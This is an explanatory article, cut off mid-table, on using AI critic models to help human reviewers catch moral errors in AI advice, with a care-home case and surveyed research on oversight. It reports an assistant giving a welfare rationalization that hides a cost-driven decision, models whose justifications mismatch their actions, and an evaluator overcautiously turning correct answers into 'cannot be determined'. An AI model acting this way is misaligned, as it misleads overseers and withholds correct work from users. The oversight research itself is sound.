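# AI critic models as aids for finding moral errors that human reviewers miss

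## What a moral critic is asked to find

A critic model, or critic, is an AI system that reads another AI system's output and lists its flaws. Researchers developed critics because people are slow and unreliable at checking long machine-written work, and early critics helped people find flaws in summaries and bugs in code. A moral critic would do the same for moral outputs, meaning answers that recommend, judge or justify conduct, such as advice on whether to report a colleague or how to divide the care of a parent. People increasingly ask chatbots such questions. It is harder to determine whether critics can help with moral outputs than with code, because a programmer can check a critic's claim by running the program, while ethical advice has no equivalent test and two careful readers may reject the same advice for incompatible reasons.

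### From the answer to the training data

A user asks a model a question, and the model writes a moral output. The critic reads both and writes a critique, which makes one or more claims that something is wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained their code critic at OpenAI to attach each comment to a quoted passage of the answer, so that a reader could see which lines the comment concerned. This format works well for false statements but badly for omissions, because there is no passage to quote.

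A reviewer then reads the answer and the critique side by side and must accept, reject or correct the answer. The reviewer may be the user who asked or a rater the developer pays to judge answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use the term "rater assistance" for giving raters an AI system that points out flaws or does part of the rating work. They want to use the resulting judgments to train models, evaluate them and monitor them in use.

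A reviewer's mistake can spread through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, raters score or rank answers, a separate model learns to predict their scores, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. If raters regularly let an error through, training rewards it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI still ultimately depends on human judgment, and that the mistakes people make under time pressure affect the trained system, which learns to produce work that looks good whether or not it is.

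### A care-home case

Suppose Mrs. Dunn, who is 82 and has early dementia, lives in a single room in a care home. The home is short of money, and its manager asks an AI assistant whether to move her to a cheaper shared room. The manager pastes in Mrs. Dunn's file and a note on the budget.

The assistant recommends the move in four courteous paragraphs. According to its reply, Mrs. Dunn lacks the capacity to decide where she lives, so the home must decide for her, in her interest. She has seemed withdrawn since the winter, and a roommate would give her company. The assistant also recommends that staff introduce the two women and hang Mrs. Dunn's photographs in the new room before she moves.

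The file contains a letter that Mrs. Dunn signed fourteen months earlier, asking to stay in her own room for as long as she lives at the home. The assistant's answer doesn't mention it. The file also records a diagnosis of early dementia, but no assessment of her capacity to make decisions. The recommendation also depends on the budget note. When the manager submits the same file without the note, the assistant recommends leaving Mrs. Dunn where she is and treats her withdrawn mood as a reason to arrange more visits.

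A good critique of this answer would contain at least three claims, one for each kind of moral error.

The missing letter is an **omission**, which means that the output leaves out a morally relevant fact, person, option or consideration. The assistant also omits an option, because it never suggests asking Mrs. Dunn. A reviewer who reads only the answer cannot see an omission. The reviewer has to know the file or think of what a file like this ought to contain.

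The claim about capacity is a **false premise**, an untrue or unsupported assumption on which the moral conclusion rests. A diagnosis of early dementia does not by itself settle whether a person can decide where to live, and without the claim about capacity, the argument that the home may decide for her fails. If the assistant had also misstated Mrs. Dunn's age as 83, that mistake would not be a false premise in this sense, because the conclusion does not depend on her age.

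The point about company is a **rationalization**, a reason that the model did not use to reach its conclusion but gave to make it look justified. This error is the oddest of the three because the stated reason may be true. Mrs. Dunn may well be lonely, and a roommate may well help. But cost decided the matter, and the answer presents the decision as being for her welfare. Neither the answer nor the file reveals this; it came out only when the budget note went missing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the goal of oversight as judging as well as a human who understood all the reasons why the system produced its output. Such a person would know about the cost, while an ordinary reviewer knows only the reasons stated in the answer.

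Real models do something similar. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that when social pressure pushes models into a wrong moral answer, it mostly changes the reasoning itself, so the reviewer reads an argument that fits its conclusion. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric* (2026), some of 13 models gave moral justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "moral error" differently, to mean a toxic, biased or otherwise offensive reply, such as answering "It is Thomas" when asked who is good at math and nothing in the context settles it. Its method repairs a reply by finding the offending content and revising or removing it. The advice about Mrs. Dunn would easily pass such a filter because its tone is kind, and deleting text could not restore her letter. The paper also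 borrows from psychology the idea of moral sensitivity, the ability to recognize that a situation has morally relevant features and to understand why they matter. This idea fits the care-home case better, because a critic needs that ability to notice that the letter is missing.

There is also some reason to expect that the polite kind of error is now more common. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, scored the written reasoning of 14 models against criteria from experts in moral philosophy. The models satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what was relevant to the case. Newer models may do better on both, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to this one test alone, especially since developers have worked hard for years to reduce harmful advice.

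### Errors and value disagreements

All of these count as errors even though people disagree so much about ethics. For a critic's purposes, a moral error is a defect in a moral output that its own author or a fair-minded reader would have to correct once someone pointed it out, whatever their moral theory. Neglecting Mrs. Dunn's letter meets this test. A reader who thinks that only welfare counts needs the letter because it is good evidence of what would make her miserable, and one who thinks that people have a right to run their own lives needs it because it records her wishes. Both would have to correct the answer.

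Now suppose the assistant writes a corrected answer. It cites the letter, points out that nobody has assessed Mrs. Dunn's capacity and advises the manager to arrange an assessment. It gives cost as the reason for the move, and still recommends the move if she proves unable to decide, because the savings would keep a night nurse on duty for thirty other residents. Many readers would think this recommendation wrong, even though they considered the same facts and reasons as the assistant and differed only over how much weight to give each one. This is a value disagreement, which is not by itself an error. If the critic listed "gives too little weight to her wishes" among the flaws, a reviewer who accepted the claim would be adopting the critic's weighting as if it corrected an error.

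Consulting experts does not resolve such disagreements. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) discuss MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice from the verdicts of a medical ethicist. MedEthEx needed one definite verdict for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Schuster and Kilov point out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. Because of this disagreement, a moral critic tested against a single ethicist's verdicts would lose points for siding with a different ethicist.

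*MOREBENCH* offers the best evidence that people can specify, at least roughly, what counts as bad moral reasoning without building in their own verdicts. Its 53 experts wrote around 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas and were told to keep them as neutral between moral theories as possible. Under the instructions, a good response takes account of all the relevant factors, makes no unwarranted assumptions (about other people's motives, for instance), and reaches a conclusion that follows from its premises. The errors in the care-home case are similar to failures to meet these standards. Another expert then reviewed each set of criteria and was told to remove any that assumed a claim that a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject.

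The researchers also checked whether the criteria favored one side. For 30 of the dilemmas, some experts wrote a strong argument for one verdict and others wrote a strong argument for the opposite verdict. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. With only 30 dilemmas, this doesn't show that the criteria are neutral, but it is consistent with their measuring how well someone argues rather than which side they take.

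This neutrality has limits. In one of the published dilemmas, a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to press on when a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. The criteria give the heaviest available penalty to a response that calls either option universally correct, although some moral philosophers would defend such a claim. The criteria can also miss rationalizations. "A roommate would give her company, company would do her good, so move her" is logically respectable, so a criterion about whether conclusions follow from premises would not flag it.

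Omissions can be hard to classify because people sometimes disagree about what is morally relevant. Suppose the care home asks for advice on its weekly menu, and the answer never mentions the animals. Readers who think animals matter morally will see a glaring omission, while those who don't will see nothing to correct. By the definition above, this is a value disagreement about who counts, even though it looks like an omission. A critic could reasonably point it out to the reviewer, as long as the critique presents it as a question and does not count it as a flaw.

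### Why a reviewer may pass the answer

The errors in the care-home answer are easy to see once someone points them out, but a reviewer might still miss them, partly because answers like this one read well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The other was the best answer the researchers found among those written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. The 286 people in the final sample were not told that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students', and agreed with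 them more often. They saw no difference in compassion.

Aharoni and colleagues worried that people might uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from such systems, but their experiment does not show anyone doing so. The passages contained no planted errors, so GPT-4 may simply have deserved its ratings.

Later studies found much the same against a stronger human adviser and in live conversation. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with the philosopher who writes the ethics column of the New York Times. Readers who did not know the source rated the two about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time when they had to pick. Because lay readers might miss subtle flaws, the researchers also recruited business students and a small panel of scholars and clergy. The panel showed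 no clear preference for the human either, though its 17 respondents were too few to settle the matter. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people chat with an adviser about how much of a possible lottery prize to give to charity. Those who chatted with an AI adviser found it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than others found their human advisers, although the donations did not differ. The similar donations are reassuring for users, but they matter less for paid raters, whose ratings are used directly in training.

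None of these studies shows how often people miss real errors. To measure that, researchers need a record of which errors an output actually contains. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a clear recent example, though it concerns code rather than ethics. In the study, 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on request. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the task's automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

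Participants did some checking beyond the automatic kind in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain the missed defects. They often checked the wrong thing. One task called for a running total of a member's charges, and the defect made the program ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the problem, because the balance should then be zero, whereas running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work might not. Even the right check did not always help, since in five tasks participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognize what it meant.

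The percentages are weak evidence about ethical advice, since even within the study participants fixed the defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% in another. The difference between a generic check and a targeted one seems more likely to apply there. A manager makes the generic check by rereading the advice about Mrs. Dunn and asking whether it sounds humane, and the advice passes. The targeted check is to open her file and look for a capacity assessment.

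## How critics learned to find flaws in code and summaries

The use of critic models assumes that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with it. Once a critic mentions Mrs. Dunn's letter, the manager needs only a minute to find it in the file. Researchers at OpenAI tested this assumption first on summaries and then on code.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) chose a task that people can do well without help, which was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a language model to imitate criticisms that people had written of such summaries. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it omits the fact that the kingdom is in a video game.

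In the main experiment, paid labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws and judged the summaries more harshly. Labelers working alone found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average, while those with help found fault with 78% and rated them 4.9.

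Labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, and a longer list of flaws is no improvement if they accept whatever the model suggests. To check for this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote the summaries also judged nearly the same share of criticisms valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). The critiques therefore led labelers to real flaws, although labelers with help still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

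Most of the model's critiques were about missing content. That is encouraging for a moral critic, but omissions from a summary are unusually easy to check, because the question determines what is relevant and the passage contains everything the summary could have left out. When a manager asks whether to move Mrs. Dunn, the question doesn't determine which facts matter, and the file may be incomplete.

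### Training CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, and from imitation to reinforcement learning. They trained their critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, in stages:

1. Contractors take code that ChatGPT wrote and insert a subtle bug. They describe the bug as if they had just caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they check that an existing critic misses each one in at least one of three attempts.
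2. The same contractors compare several critiques of the altered code. They score each critique on whether it catches the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it is overall.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall scores.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques earn high scores from the reward model.
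5. When the critic reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one.

The search makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the answer, so that it has to comment on something. It generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic extend each with another quotation and comment. After four rounds, it selects the critique with the highest value of:

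reward model's score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection for each setting.

When contractors compared two critiques of ordinary flawed code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when they had a description of a planted bug to check the critiques against. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did far worse in the team's automated tests. But training on planted bugs taught the critic to pass over kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. A moral critic could likewise learn to ignore rationalizations if people mostly plant missing letters and unsupported diagnoses.

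The researchers tested the finished critic on code with naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a different comparison, between CriticGPT and ChatGPT. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models caught substantially more of the bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

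Other contractors edited critiques drafted by CriticGPT. Readers preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, but the edited critiques were no more popular than CriticGPT's own. They were more accurate, since contractors often deleted comments from the draft, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than those people wrote alone.

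In one of the paper's experiments, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. Critiques gave them no significant benefit. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the bugs were too difficult for the critic to find. Stronger critics might well do better, but the result is a reason for caution in ethics, where reviewers never have a program to run.

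### Errors in answers that raters had called flawless

The result closest to moral outputs comes from a smaller test in the same paper. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of this data was not code, although the critic had trained on code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers by this much only 6% of the time.

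McAleese and colleagues do not describe these errors or sort them by type, so the result does not show that the critic found any moral errors. The errors may all have been wrong facts, faulty arithmetic or ignored instructions.

The gap between 24% and 6% also overstates what the critiques contributed, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average to begin with. Nobody had planted flaws in these answers, so there was no record to show whether a contractor who lowered a rating had seen a real error or had merely found the critique convincing. The test does suggest that a critic's skill can extend beyond the material it trained on, but a similar test with known errors would be needed to show that it extends to ethical advice.

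### Critiques guided by ethical principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), published between the two OpenAI papers, is a more direct precedent for moral critiques. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They gave a model prompts that people had written to provoke bad behavior, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it often answered harmfully. They then told it to criticize its answer according to a written principle, for instance by identifying anything harmful, unethical, racist or illegal, and to rewrite the answer. They did the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and trained a model on the rewritten answers.

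No reviewer read the critiques along the way. When Bai and colleagues inspected samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. After two rounds, the answer already condemns theft and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should state more strongly that theft is illegal. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation suggests that a child is asking.

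A model trained on human judgments of harm still rated the rewritten answers as less harmful. In large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well. Constitutional AI is therefore weak evidence for critics that assist people. An invented child does little damage when only a model reads the claim and then writes an acceptable answer, but a human reviewer might believe it. A critic using the principle in the wifi example would also miss polite errors like those in the advice about Mrs. Dunn.

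Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, gave models more theory to use in critiquing their own answers. Each of six models drafted an answer and then, in the same response, acted as a critical evaluator, drawing on a set of ideas from ethics (including duties, consequences, virtues and care), law or psychology. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version in which the evaluator simply reflected on the draft.

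The benefit depended on the task. Ethical critique raised accuracy on questions about common misconceptions in all six models, by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. On questions that test for social stereotypes, it helped three models, hurt two and left one unchanged. Psychological critique produced the sharpest contrast in Gemma 27B, a Google model, where it raised accuracy on misconceptions by 6.1 points and lowered accuracy on stereotypes by the same amount.

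Excessive caution explains most of that loss. One question describes two neighbors, an unemployed person with low vision and an engineer with glasses at a large technology company, and asks which of them works as a developer. The draft answer, the engineer, was correct, but the evaluator changed it to "cannot be determined" on the grounds that engineers are not always developers. Psychological critique turned 126 of Gemma 27B's correct answers into wrong ones, and 122 of those were neutral answers of this kind. A moral critic could fail in the same way, by pushing every recommendation toward "it depends."

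Ethical critique helped more consistently with harmful requests, where it protected all six models better than simple reflection did. This fits the finding in *MOREBENCH* that models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at identifying what was relevant to a case. None of the tests of ethical critique involved open-ended moral advice, and the questions about misconceptions and stereotypes had fixed answers.

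### Critiques of critiques

If critics make false claims, someone has to check them. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed that criticizing a critique is easier than writing the critique, and that a further round is easier still. They tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. On high school mathematics, people who answered from scratch were right 66% of the time. Accuracy was 83% for those who compared two other people's answers and 91% for those who also saw two critiques of those answers. Some of the gain comes from pooling more people's work, since a majority vote among five direct answers reached 82%.

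The advantage was less consistent when people checked a model that was better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone, and a large version of the Qwen model scored 63%. Participants scored 69% after reading the model's answers, 70% after also reading its critiques, and 66% after also reading its critiques of those critiques. These last three scores differ by only a few questions, so the extra rounds made little difference here.

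Models often did poorly at the same exercise. When a smaller Qwen model compared two wrong answers, it reached the correct answer only about 1% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but they may still share blind spots. If two pieces of advice both ignore Mrs. Dunn's letter, little in the comparison would point a critic to it.

Every question in these experiments had a single correct answer, but the approach could still help with some moral critiques. A second critic with access to the file could confirm that the letter exists, or report that the first critic had made it up. The second critic would be less useful for deciding how much the letter should count.

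### Training critics without an answer key

By 2026, researchers were training models with critiques of creative writing, research reports and other work that has no checkable answer, and they commonly had another model do the scoring. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one large model both wrote the critiques and scored the answers. This saves a lot of human work, but such a model will probably overlook the same flaws when scoring as it does when critiquing.

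In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) designed a more demanding reward. Their critic wrote four critiques of each draft, a writing model revised the draft in response to each one, and a larger model judged the results. A critique earned a high score if it identified a real weakness, the writing model followed it, and the revision improved on that point.

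The trained critic's advice raised scores on a writing benchmark by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for an untrained critic fifteen times its size. A second draft written without any critique gained 1.0 points, and one written after a critique of a different text gained about half a point. This comparison is the best part of the study because it shows that the content of the critiques contributed to the improvement beyond the effect of a second try.

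The method rewards critiques that the reader follows, which is risky for human reviewers because a person may follow a critique that is forceful but wrong. Critiques must also identify a real weakness, but this protects reviewers only to the extent that the judge can recognize one. Kim and colleagues checked their judge against another company's model, and the two picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. But two models can agree and both be wrong, especially about ethics, where they may have learned similar habits from similar text.

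Kim and colleagues also found that larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated higher but that hardly improved the same writing model's revisions. A critique's usefulness depends partly on who reads it, so a critic that has learned to advise a language model may give poor advice to a tired care-home manager.

Some open-ended work can eventually be checked against results. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic that assesses ideas for machine-learning research before anyone tries them. It first learned from about 11,000 critiques written by Google's Gemini, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 62%. Further training on 15,500 ideas that the researchers had labeled by running them raised it to 67%. Nobody can test a moral recommendation this way. The home could move Mrs. Dunn and see whether she was happier, but a good outcome would not show that ignoring her letter had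 been right.

### What carries over to moral outputs

Much of CriticGPT's training would work for ethical advice with few changes. People can take a sound answer, delete the mention of Mrs. Dunn's letter or add an unsupported claim about her capacity, and describe the change. Raters can then use that description when they compare critiques. Reviewers can also confirm omissions and false premises like these in the file far more quickly than they can find them, which is the advantage critics depend on.

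Agreement among raters is harder to preserve. Contractors disagreed about critiques of code when they had no planted bug to refer to, and raters of moral critiques would also bring different values. If most of them cared more about autonomy than about cost, the reward model would learn that preference, and the critic would report the opposite weighting as a flaw. Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques may be a poor training signal for subjective tasks, since every answer may draw an objection from someone. They also suggested that critics might help with such tasks, because a labeler could pick out the criticisms that matter to them without having to think of them all.

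Critics help least with rationalizations. OpenAI acknowledged that its work on CriticGPT focused on errors that a critic can point out in one place, and a rationalization may not be confined to one place. In Mrs. Dunn's case, a reviewer could confirm the critic's claim only by asking the assistant again without the budget note.

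## Finding what a moral answer leaves out

The missing letter ought to suit a critic best of all the errors in the advice about Mrs. Dunn, because a reviewer can confirm it quickly. In studies, language models asked to list what matters in a moral dilemma produce most of what professional philosophers list and a good deal more. But they often do little better than guessing when given a text and asked whether anything is missing from it. These results are compatible, and together they suggest how to build a critic that finds omissions.

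### What models list and what philosophers list

The comparison with philosophers relies on the criteria in *MOREBENCH*. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point that a good response should include or avoid. Nearly 39% of them concern identifying what is relevant. The rest concern clear reasoning, weighing considerations against each other, practical help and avoiding harm. The expert also gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. A judge model then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the response's score is:

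weight of the criteria handled correctly ÷ total weight of all criteria

A response handles a criterion correctly if it includes a point with a positive weight or avoids one with a negative weight. The formula adds up the absolute values of the weights.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that this set-up compares different tasks, because the philosophers wrote lists while the models wrote essays, and nobody expects an essay to cover every relevant consideration. They therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria, using 100 of the dilemmas, and had the benchmark's judge model check whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's list. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0% of the philosophers' content, GPT-5.4 captured 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. The same models' essays had scored 68% to 72% on the same dilemmas.

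This gap is a reason for optimism about critic models. The assistant that ignored Mrs. Dunn's letter might well have listed "wishes she has already expressed" if asked what bears on the decision. A critic may not need to know more about ethics than the model it checks if it answers a different question.

The percentages are somewhat suspect. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2%, within eight points of the best result, which suggests that the test may be easy to pass with general statements. Zhu and Lazar found that model-written criteria were more general than the philosophers', and a line such as "considers everyone affected" could match several specific points.

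Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared on only one side, including a point only if two methods agreed that it was unique. One method converted each criterion into a string of numbers representing its meaning and looked for a close match on the other side. In the other, GPT-5.4 read both lists in full and identified what was unique to each. The researchers applied both methods to the 100 dilemmas where the first had found the most points unique to the philosophers, which should favor the philosophers. Across 11 models, they still found 5,748 points unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the philosophers, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

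In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose lead singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher pointed out that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the feature anyway. Only GPT-5.4 pointed out that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias the decision and that an investigation was still under way. All four points seem useful.

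The totals look different once they are broken down by subject:

| Main subject of the point | Only in philosophers' lists | Only in models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |

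Nearly all of the models' lead comes from the last two rows. In the first three rows combined, models had 1,448 unique points and philosophers had 1,330. Many of the models' extra points are advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion, frame the dilemma fairly or suggest concrete steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that advice about moral reasoning may not count as a substantive moral consideration.

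Some of the lead also comes from longer lists. In a random sample of dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the philosophers' 23, and had the highest ratio of unique points, 4.44 to 1. GPT-5.4 also judged which points were unique. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote lists about as long as the philosophers' and had a ratio of 1.63 to 1.

There is good evidence that philosophers and models each catch things the other misses, but the 2.26 figure shouldn't be read as meaning that models notice twice as much. Philosophers more often mentioned effects on careers, reputations and institutions, while models more often mentioned deception, dignity and humiliation. Even the advice about reasoning can be useful to a critic, though it states no facts about the case. A critic that followed the advice to "distinguish fact from assumption" might notice that nobody had assessed Mrs. Dunn's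 capacity.

A small study of software design found a similar pattern. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had one AI agent draft ethical requirements for a planned product while another, the "ethics advocate," pointed out ethical problems in the draft. For comparison, they interviewed one researcher about each product for 30 to 40 minutes. For an app that translates Saudi Sign Language, the agents found 7 of the 13 requirements from the interview and 12 relevant ones that the interview had missed. For a system that detects fake reviews, the agents found 7 of the 8 requirements from the interview and added 4.

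The advocate did not clearly improve coverage of the requirements from the interviews. A single prompt with no advocate found 8 of 13 for the first product and 6 of 8 for the second. The advocate helped mainly by adding extra requirements for the sign-language app, where the single prompt added only one. This is only weak evidence that a critic is better at adding to a person's list than at reproducing it, because there were just two products with one interview each.

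### When the relevant facts are buried

The dilemmas in *MOREBENCH* are at most 393 words long, and most of their details matter. A care-home file is much longer, and Mrs. Dunn's letter might appear between a podiatry appointment and a note about her hearing aid.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models 12 short moral scenarios from earlier research and asked them, among other things, which features of each case mattered morally. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human response to each scenario. Another 590 people then compared responses in pairs. Four of the six models beat these human responses at identifying what mattered, and none did significantly worse.

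The researchers then prepared 12 new scenarios, removing morally loaded words and surrounding the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. This time three models did significantly worse than the human responses, and the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed the most. Based on the estimates, people would prefer its list of relevant features to the human one about 53% of the time on the standard scenarios, but 41% on the new ones.

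Kilov and colleagues suggest that standard scenarios make the model's task much easier, because the people who write them leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that make clear what is at stake. But the two sets also differed in other ways. The standard scenarios were public and may have been in the models' training data, and the people who judged the new set were mostly British rather than North American. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on the new scenarios, which raises the question of how well untrained judges can recognize a good list.

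All six models are now old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant details better. But a newer critic that does well on tidy dilemmas may still do badly on a real file, so testing it only on tidy dilemmas probably won't be enough.

### Noticing that something is missing

Listing what matters in a case is different from noticing what is missing from an answer. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the second ability with a simple task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines.

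The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. Most models scored below 50. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored at least 86 on code and nearly 99.5 on poems. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing.

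Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text as it writes. Attention can pick up an inserted line but has nothing to pick up where a line was deleted. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%. A critic can't use this remedy, because it would have to find the omission before it could place the marker.

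Ethical advice has no original version to compare it with. A closer parallel comes from medicine, where AI systems called scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether another model could read the transcript and the draft and detect what the draft left out. They started with notes they had repaired and checked against the transcript. They then made 293 flawed notes by removing a fact and another 202 by adding or altering content.

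The researchers then tried eight designs for the judge, the model that rates the notes. The designs differed in whether the judge checked the note only for accuracy or also for completeness, gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times. The researchers measured how often each design rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

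In practice, nobody has a clean version to compare against, and the results on single notes were worse. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Some designs that gave verdicts flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also nearly a third of the clean notes. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and having software search for a better prompt did not produce a usable detector. More time to reason helped somewhat, but the gap between detecting added content and detecting missing content widened. A model from a second company showed the same gap, although one design using it caught about 20% of the notes with omissions with few false alarms.

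Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. The remedy they recommend includes a system they designed, and the physician who checked many of the results is also the lead author. However, they released their prompts and judgments on the constructed notes, and one of the judges that did little better than chance on omissions came from their product.

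People don't seem to have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They could have used help with both, but a critic that simply looks for problems would mostly help them with errors that are visible on the page.

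### Listing first, then checking

The remedy is to stop asking the model whether anything is missing. It first lists what the case establishes, and then checks each item against the text. A question about absence becomes a series of questions about presence, which models answer well. Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The stepwise version works like this:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts. It finds about 39.
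2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks each fact against the note and reports whether it is there.
4. The system takes a second look at the facts that seem to be absent.
5. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the single-prompt version, one model does the listing and checking, then scores the note out of 10. It runs three times and flags the note if at least two scores are below 10. The prompt's instructions came from the software that had searched for better prompts. They achieved little during that search, when the model could not reason before answering, but began to work once it could.

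| | Stepwise version | Single-prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | A score |

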